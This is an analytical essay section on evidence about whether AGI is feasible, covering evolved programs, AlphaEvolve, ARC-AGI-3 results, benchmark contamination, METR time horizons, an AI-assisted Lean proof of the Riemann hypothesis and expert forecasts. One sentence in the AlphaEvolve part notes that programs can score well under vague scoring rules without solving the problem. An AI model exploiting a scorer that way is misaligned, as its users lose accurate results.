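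No single simpler function was essential for EQU to evolve. It evolved in some populations whichever one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded, and the successful populations reached it by very different paths. In one lineage, 18 of the 111 genetic changes leading to EQU were harmful when they occurred. The last change before EQU appeared cut the program's rate of reproduction by more than half, but EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed that change. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful step of this kind.

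Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding the right intermediate steps, and replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly such steps. That is a good answer to someone who doubts that selection can build complex things at all, but it doesn't show whether similar steps were rewarded on the way to human intelligence. Under the hypothesis Shulman and Bostrom call Hard Intelligence, they were not, and evolution on most planets would be in the position of the 50 populations that never evolved EQU.

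The experiment is more encouraging for engineers, because they can choose the rewards. But Lenski and colleagues already knew that EQU can be built from simpler logic functions, and nobody has a comparable list of simpler abilities from which general intelligence can be built.

### Evolving a way to learn

Programs that evolve in Avida perform fixed functions. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve programs that learn. Each candidate had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from its mistakes. All three started empty. Mutations inserted, removed or changed instructions from a list of 65 mathematical operations, nearly all at secondary-school level. In each round, the computer picked a few candidates at random, copied the best of them with a mutation and discarded the oldest candidate in the population.

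Even for a trivial learning task, a good program could be as rare as one in $10^{12}$. Random search failed on harder tasks, but evolution succeeded. In one experiment, it reinvented a two-layer neural network together with backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to correct the weights. In another, the evolved programs sorted tiny photographs into two classes better than a simple neural network did, and they rediscovered several techniques that researchers had developed to improve training.

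Human researchers took decades to reach some of these ideas, whereas a typical run lasted five days. At the speeds that Real and colleagues report, a run could test between about $10^{11}$ and $4\times10^{12}$ programs, since each test took a fraction of a millisecond. Natural selection cannot test an animal that quickly. These runs are good evidence that computers can speed up selection enormously when the test is short.

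The researchers also gave evolution a good deal of help by supplying the division into three parts, the procedure for presenting examples and a clear score. The best programs were still small image classifiers, well behind what human experts could build in 2020.

### Language models as the source of mutations

Nearly all random changes to a program make it worse or do nothing. By 2024 researchers had begun using language models to propose changes instead. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes as an imitation of natural selection. It keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model reads a few of the better ones and writes altered versions. An evaluator, which the user normally supplies, runs and scores them, and the best join the population. *Adapting AlphaEvolve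 to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system also maintains variety, for example by letting groups of programs evolve separately on "islands". This makes it less likely that the whole population gets stuck on the same early success.

In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs 49. Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how well any fast method can approximate the answers to certain planning problems, including a version of the travelling salesman's search for the shortest route. The approach doesn't depend on one company's models, since *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

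AlphaEvolve shows how much informed guesses can improve selection. But its guesses come from a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing and code, which makes the process more like selective breeding than natural selection. It is therefore weaker evidence that selection could produce intelligence from nothing.

AlphaEvolve's users also have to know what to reward. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts worked for many months to find constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions, because they often worked out the details of what they wanted only after seeing some results. If the scoring rules are vague, a program can score well without solving the problem.

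None of these experiments has evolved a general intelligence, in large part because general intelligence is hard to score. A computer can check a multiplication method almost instantly, but testing whether a candidate program can learn an unfamiliar job might require giving it several weeks' worth of experience, then repeating the test for millions of other candidates.

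## What present AI systems show

A single machine that can do a task disproves the claim that no machine can, regardless of how it does the task or what else it can't do. Successes are much weaker evidence that AGI has arrived. Even a thousand successes show that a machine is an AGI only if AGI means success at those tasks, or at a wider set of tasks that they fairly represent.

A failure shows only that one AI system, run in one way, didn't do the task on that occasion. During 2026, several systems went from almost complete failure to almost complete success on a test meant to measure the gap between machines and people.

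### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of 135 small video games, which François Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. Nobody explains what the colours represent, what the actions do or how to win. In one game, the player has to work out that a shape on the screen is a bucket, turn it the right way and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. ARC Prize (2026) keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can memorise them.

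ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public in San Francisco. They played in 90-minute sessions, had one attempt at each game and earned $5 for every game they solved. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people beat it, and on that basis it calls the test "100% solvable by humans".

That doesn't mean one person could solve all of it. In the 25 games ARC Prize has made public, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it, but only two of fourteen solved one of the hardest.

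ARC Prize scores a system by comparing the number of actions it needs on each level with the number needed by the median person among those who completed that level. A score of 100% means, roughly, that the system finished every level at least as efficiently as that person, which is considerably better than a typical member of the public would do.

The best model at launch scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains why two models from that spring did no better. They often noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. They also mistook the games for ones from their training data, such as Tetris or Frogger. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push things, and it never recovered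 from that mistake.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two set-ups. The standard one gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses an adapter with the developer's own tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets too long. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives later results for both set-ups.

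| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without the set-up used. The score almost certainly belongs in the last column, because Faisal gives 81.2% as the model's standard score.

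### Which score counts?

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up. OpenAI had argued for the other approach in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), saying that agents do best when they remember what they have done.

OpenAI has a good point. A person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, and nobody would think it fairer to erase her thoughts after every move and leave her with a notepad. The adapter also contains no information about the games. The standard set-up is better for comparing developers, but the higher score is a legitimate answer to the question of whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game.

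Memory also made more difference than reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no extra reasoning, but only 62.7% in the standard set-up with maximum reasoning.

Zeng and colleagues got an even larger improvement from software alone. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games in ARC Prize's test. When they had the same model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened on the screen and use it to plan, the score rose to 95%. They reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, an advantage the human players didn't have. Even so, it would have been wrong to conclude from the July score that such models can't learn unfamiliar games, because a model that already existed could do so with this software.

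Astra did something similar in the official test, using the notation it invented to track objects, rules and plans. With the adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But it cost far more than a person. At most 110 of the 135 games are hidden, so a run costing more than $17,000 cost over $150 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted.

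ARC Prize warned from the start that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it doesn't call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

When ARC Prize published the human data, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The gap between people and machines in that data has since closed, at least with the adapters, and ARC Prize is preparing a fourth version for early 2027 that will test whether machines can invent new ideas. A critic could call this moving the goalposts, but ARC Prize's warning is sound. Faisal reports that a tiny model with 76 million adjustable numbers, trained from scratch, scored 36% on the public leaderboard for the previous version, ARC-AGI-2. Nobody would call such a model generally intelligent,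 yet the competition's winner a year earlier had scored only 24% on the private leaderboard, where the 2026 winner scored 91%.

### Leaked answers and broken tests

Landgrebe and Smith argue that high scores are weak evidence of ability because many benchmarks are faulty. One fault is contamination, where a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers. A student who has seen the exam paper may get full marks without understanding the subject.

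Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public software projects. Leading models were scoring about 80% on it when OpenAI stopped reporting its results in February 2026. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

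Remembering solutions makes models look better than they are, but many of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct programs, which makes models look worse. The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed, where flaws would be more common than in the rest of the benchmark.

A newer version, SWE-bench Pro, includes problems from private code that models are unlikely to have seen. Leading models at first scored about 23% on it, while comparable models had scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the difference. They add that a review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects contamination in every setting. Any high score on a public test is therefore open to some doubt.

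Contamination can't explain success on a problem that nobody had solved, because there was no answer to leak into the training data. The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 are nearly as safe from contamination. Developers can still train a model on similar games, and Landgrebe and Smith are right that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. But people also get good at unfamiliar games by practising on similar ones, which is quite different from knowing the answers.

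Landgrebe and Smith also concede that faulty benchmarks weaken the case that machines have general intelligence without providing a case that they never will.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tries to put very different tasks on one scale. It measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

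In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour, and METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months. Newsroom America reports that the November 2026 update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that progress is also becoming harder to measure.

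The hours are hours of human work. A model with a 24-hour horizon, for example, would succeed about half the time on tasks of this kind that take a skilled person three eight-hour working days. This doesn't mean that the model would take 24 hours, or that it could replace a professional for half of every week.

Most employers would want better odds. METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall smoothly as tasks get longer. If $p$ is the probability that a model completes a task of length $t$, and $h$ is its time horizon, then

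$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ describes how sharply performance falls. The leading model of March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour and 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, which makes $\beta$ about 1. If the same slope applied to a model with a 24-hour horizon, it would have this pattern:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
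|---|---|
| 50% | 24 hours |
| 80% | 6 hours |
| 90% | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 99% | About 15 minutes |

The slope varies between models, so the table illustrates the effect and isn't a measurement of any particular one.

Unreliability matters less when mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose a programmer can test at once whether a program works. If a model has even odds of success and its attempts are independent, five attempts will produce at least one working program 97% of the time. In practice, a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason, which lowers those odds. Someone who asks for legal advice can't test the answers this way.

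Some of METR's newest tasks require judgement, and models did much worse on these. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America suggests that the difference comes from how models are trained. Developers have made them much better at programming and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which a computer can check automatically. It is harder to reward a model for choosing a good research question, because success is difficult to define and may take years to confirm.

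### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most impressive result so far comes from mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the prime numbers in 1859, and by 2026 it was the most famous open problem in the field. Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are divisible only by 1 and themselves.

Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number $x$, about one number in $\ln x$ is prime, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate, written $\mathrm{li}(n)$, of how many primes there are up to $n$. The true number is $\pi(n)$. If Riemann was right, then for every $n$ from 2,657 upwards,

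$$|\pi(n)-\mathrm{li}(n)|<\frac{\sqrt n\,\ln n}{8\pi}.$$

For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion. The estimate is about 38,000 too high, and the formula allows an error of about 1.1 million. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) gives an informal version: primes are about as evenly spread as they would be if every number $x$ had an independent chance of $1/\ln x$ of being prime.

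On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. A conventional paper would have run to more than 250,000 pages, so he published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs whose every step a computer can check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

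A proof this long raises the question of whether the checking program could have made a mistake. Aaronson mentions that bugs in Lean's core once allowed people to prove that 0 equals 1. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities explain how they checked Alpöge's proof within a day:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
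- Dozens of people ran the code and got the same result.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly this statement and not a similar but easier one.
- Several checking programs, written independently and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proofs that they can't accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

The proof is correct, and nobody could have copied it from training data.

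### Who did what

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Alpöge's account of the work. He says he had been trying to combine two different ideas in a simplified "toy" problem, where they gave a very easy proof of a celebrated result related to the Riemann hypothesis. He then found a more general setting that resembled the toy problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

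The proof adapts an argument that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on an easier counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis. Part of Stepanov's method has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude replaced it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. For a sum of length $X$, Claude proposed a chain of length $\sqrt X$. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline starts on 6 October, with a related announcement by OpenAI, and ends on 16 November.

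Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows AGI has arrived. He argues that if AGI had arrived, Claude wouldn't have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide the process. He is right that the proof is not evidence that a machine can do research on its own.

But this is a very high standard for general intelligence, since no person had proved the hypothesis in 167 years, with or without help. AI systems have also found new mathematics with much less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that *Quanta* contrasted Alpöge's months of work with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that the release included a weaker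 form of the Riemann hypothesis.

Marcus's stronger objection is that the success may not carry over to other fields. Claude and Alpöge relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. Medicine and business have nothing similar. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was a great achievement but didn't lead to much outside chess.

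Comparing Claude to Deep Blue underrates Claude, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude can also write software, play ARC-AGI-3 and discuss contract law. But METR's results support Marcus's main point. Models are much better at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and nobody has shown that this ability leads to good judgement on other tasks.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raise a different objection, arguing in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians want proofs they can understand and share, and that nobody yet understands this one. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but the hypothesis is still proved. Their objection does show that a machine can do one part of a mathematician's job superbly and leave another part undone. Aaronson expects that people will take years to work out the ideas behind the proof,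 while Alpöge thinks the proof will soon become much simpler.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience. An employee who makes a mistake on Monday can usually avoid it on Friday, and after a year she knows things about her workplace that nobody wrote down. Most language models lack this ability because their weights stay fixed after training. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for storing memories.

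Software can partly substitute for lasting memory. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues, whose paper won first prize at ARC Prize 2026, gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, which the model could search by writing code. The adapter results show how well such substitutes can work over the course of a game.

Nobody knows whether notes and records would be enough for a job that takes months. A complete record is less useful if the model can't tell which parts matter, and some skills are hard to put into notes. Buntz describes an experiment in which AI agents worked as researchers for six days with a budget of $3,000 each. They reviewed earlier work, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers, which reviewers recommended rejecting. The agents kept pursuing weak hypotheses and had trouble using the reviewers' comments, although learning from criticism is a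 large part of a new researcher's first year.

This weakness counts against calling present systems AGI under any definition that includes learning a job. It is weaker evidence that AGI is infeasible, because no theorem prevents a machine from changing its weights as it works. The difficulty is doing so without damaging what it has already learned.

### Driving and housework

Yann LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that a ten-year-old can clear the dinner table without being trained for it. In his view, AI systems that write essays and pass exams still lack the understanding of the physical world that makes this possible.

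Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other American cities. This refutes the claim that machines can't drive in ordinary traffic, although Waymo's cars keep to areas the company has prepared for. LeCun's point about learning is harder to answer. A person who learns to drive in 20 hours, at 30 miles an hour, covers 600 miles. Waymo had driven 20 million miles on public roads, and billions more in simulation, before it opened the Phoenix service to everyone.

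In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it still made mistakes. Machines can therefore transfer some physical skills to new places, but far less well than a child, who can help in any kitchen after being shown once.

How much this matters depends on whether AGI has to do physical tasks. If it only has to do cognitive ones, a machine could qualify without being able to load a dishwasher. LeCun would reply that physical understanding is part of thinking, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that at least some very advanced thinking doesn't require a machine to have learned about the world as a child does.

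### Which claims of impossibility survive?

Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines can't cope with sequences of symbols absent from their training material is false as a general claim. The hidden games and the proof both required long sequences that no training data contained. These results don't refute a narrower version of the prediction, limited to surroundings that keep changing in irregular ways, which are Landgrebe and Smith's main concern. Arithmetic and games with fixed rules don't change like that. Months of work in an ordinary office would test their view much better.

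The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it harder to believe that deep mathematical work depends on something in the brain that a computer can't imitate. It doesn't affect the Gödelian argument of Lucas and Penrose, who claim that people can see the truth of certain statements that a given formal system can't prove. Lean is a formal system, and the Riemann hypothesis is a statement it can prove.

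The results also do not affect Johannes Jaeger's claim that only living things can set their own goals, because Alpöge chose the problem and ARC Prize decided what would count as winning.

Van Rooij and colleagues claim that present systems are "decoys" that are wrong in exponentially many situations. This claim is the hardest to test. If a system responded as a person might in each of 1,000 randomly chosen situations, its error rate would probably be below 0.3%. But 300 binary digits can describe about $2\times10^{90}$ situations, and 0.3% of them is still $6\times10^{87}$. Both a nearly perfect system and a person could therefore be wrong in exponentially many situations.

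No test score can count against the claim in this form, because a test covers only a limited number of cases. To make the claim testable, van Rooij and colleagues would have to specify a fair way to choose situations and an error rate below which they would no longer call a system a decoy.

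## What experts believe and how past predictions fared

Expert opinion adds little independent evidence that AGI is possible. Experts notice weaknesses that outsiders miss, and some have seen systems that their companies haven't released, but most are weighing evidence that anyone can read about, such as the fact that brains are physical and the speed at which models are improving. If a thousand researchers change their minds after reading the same report, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that report. Expert opinion is more useful for judging when AGI might arrive, because the data leave gaps that judgement has to fill, and people can check how earlier forecasts turned out.

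### What 76% of researchers doubted

The best-known sceptical result comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025 with a report by 24 researchers. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents, drawn from the AAAI's wider community, thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

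This answer concerns today's methods, and someone who gives it may still expect AGI by another route. Other answers in the survey suggest that many respondents did. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, using explicit rules and logic. The panel's chapter on robots and other AI systems with bodies says that "there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level performance.

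The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research, according to AAAI (2025), and about a fifth were students. People chose which topics to answer, so the 76% may describe a much smaller group. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, while the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* reports 36% for its own topic. If the AGI questions had similar response rates, between about 150 and 260 people answered them, and those with strong views were probably the most likely to respond.

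It is also hard to say whether later events have proved the 76% wrong. The models of 2026 are neural networks like those of 2025, but developers have trained them much more heavily by rewarding correct answers. Some respondents might count that as the same approach, and others as the new one they thought was needed.

### Two questions with answers 69 years apart

In 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked when people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the years in which the combined forecasts reached a 10% and a 50% chance, alongside the result of a similar 2022 survey.

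| Milestone | 10% chance (2023 survey) | 50% chance (2023 survey) | 50% chance (2022 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Both questions were about technical feasibility, not about when employers would adopt the machines. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that beat people at every task could presumably do every job. The two dates should therefore be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Perhaps people pictured something like translating a page when they read "task" and a nurse's whole working week when they read "occupation".

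Whatever the reason, the researchers can't have had a settled date in mind, because the wording of the question changed their answers more than a year of rapid progress did. Over that year, which included the release of GPT-4, the first date moved by 13 years and the second by 48.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, as well as "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate forecasting records. In April and May 2026 it asked them about a commercially available system that would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

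The figure that people usually quote from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is the median expert's date of 2050. It comes with a condition. Panellists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 80%. They then gave dates on the assumption that this would happen. The median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. For someone who held all these median views, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be

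$$0.8\times0.5=40\%,$$

and it wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published much earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", which arrives when a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. All six authors expect this in 2027. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, and they give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

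The second milestone is more demanding than the institute's standard of performance, so different definitions can't explain this disagreement. The median expert's views imply only about a 20% chance of reaching the easier target by 2039. Timing may explain some of the gap, since the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results. The institute also asked when most panellists would *agree* that the system exists, which could be some time after it first does.

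The main disagreement is about whether AI will speed up AI research enough to bring the later stages quickly. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts mostly because of an estimate by METR, the evaluator that measures time horizons. METR judged that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

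They responded by keeping only the model runs that matched the new estimate. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher then became February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. This is reasonable if METR is right, but when an uncertain measurement contradicts a model this sharply, the measurement, the model or both may be wrong. METR said it would not be surprised by a true overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and at 1.3 much of the case for 2027 would disappear.

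Other forecasters moved their dates after reading METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collects several of these revisions, including one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, though he adds that many sceptics remain. Because the revisions respond to the same report, they are much weaker evidence than the same number of early forecasts made independently.

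### People who build AI and people who don't

In *The AI expectations gap*, Anthropic economists Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of the company's staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but 5% of US workers, think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The samples, taken in August, were 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

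Reaching either milestone would not amount to AGI. A system could make a great discovery in chemistry without being able to run a school. Much of the staff's current work is programming, which AI already does well.

Anthropic's staff have reasons to be biased. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply for a job there, and employees benefit if investors and customers share that expectation. But the staff also know more about how the models perform. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the other adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now, and in both, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the groups disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, not about how it affects the economy.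 The survey can't show how much of that disagreement comes from the staff's better information and how much from their greater enthusiasm.

The academics in the AAAI survey have interests too. A researcher who has spent twenty years on symbolic methods would probably like those methods to prove necessary for AGI. Such interests are a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker, such as a record of successful forecasts.

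### Simon's twenty years and Dreyfus's chess game

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 1985 no machine could hold an ordinary conversation or clean a house. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the failure, because Simon was predicting what machines would be capable of. More than forty years after his deadline, machines still can't do all human work, which in Simon's wording includes physical work.

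Simon had already been too optimistic about chess. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, if the rules allowed it to compete. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 39 years later. Simon and Newell were wrong about the date but right that a computer could do it. A missed deadline for AGI likewise doesn't show that AGI is impossible.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus became the best-known critic of these forecasts. In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he wrote that no existing chess program could play even amateur chess. People often misreport this as a prediction that computers would never play good chess. When an MIT program beat Dreyfus two years later, his opponents treated the game as a refutation of that supposed prediction.

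Chess counts against Dreyfus's more general argument. He thought programs would struggle because the number of possible continuations grows so quickly, whereas a strong player sees at once which part of the board matters. He was right about the growth and human players, but Deep Blue won by examining some 200 million positions a second, without seeing the board as Kasparov did. Dreyfus wrongly assumed that machines needed an ability they lacked. Today's critics may be making the same mistake when they point to a human ability that current models don't have, although chess is a much narrower test than general intelligence.

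### Forecasts from the 2020s

Recent forecasters have more often been too cautious, at least about mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a forecasting tournament. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). One result can't prove either probability wrong, but this one favours the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by a factor of $8.6/2.3\approx3.7$.

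A later panel made a similar error. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Spreading that 60% evenly over fifteen years gives about 4% for 2026. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced proofs for two of the problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

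Even forecasts for the next few months were too low. In spring 2026, the institute's median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, which was already most of the predicted gain.

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. By early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, expected fully automated coding in late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines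 Update* (2026) moved that date to mid-2028, and the November update moved the group's forecasts earlier again. Until the middle of 2026, progress was faster than the broad panels expected but slower than *AI 2027* predicted.

Most of these tests come from mathematics and programming. Experts who underestimated AI in those fields may not be equally wrong about a system that must match professionals in every office job, including jobs that depend on judgement.

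### How forecasters missed the Riemann hypothesis

The clearest recent failure was in predicting when the Riemann hypothesis would be settled, a question with an exact answer. Levent Alpöge and Claude released their proof in November 2026. Days earlier, the central estimate on Metaculus, a website that combines its members' predictions, was 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. Häggström reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only a month before the proof.

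The Metaculus estimate was probably a little out of date, since many members don't revise their numbers often. Mowshowitz thinks they really expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, but much later than 2026. Claude did no better when someone asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It didn't consider that the person might be asking because a proof already existed.

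Sceptics' statements need the same careful reading as Dreyfus's. In September 2024 Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the problem. Marcus now looks too dismissive, but he was complaining about hype and did not predict that AI would fail by a particular date.

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems". Two weeks after the proof, it is too early to judge his warning, but forecasters can misjudge what an achievement requires as well as when it will happen, as they did with chess.

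The proof then changed expectations about another famous problem, whether P equals NP. Within a week, traders on a real-money prediction market raised the implied chance of a solution before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.
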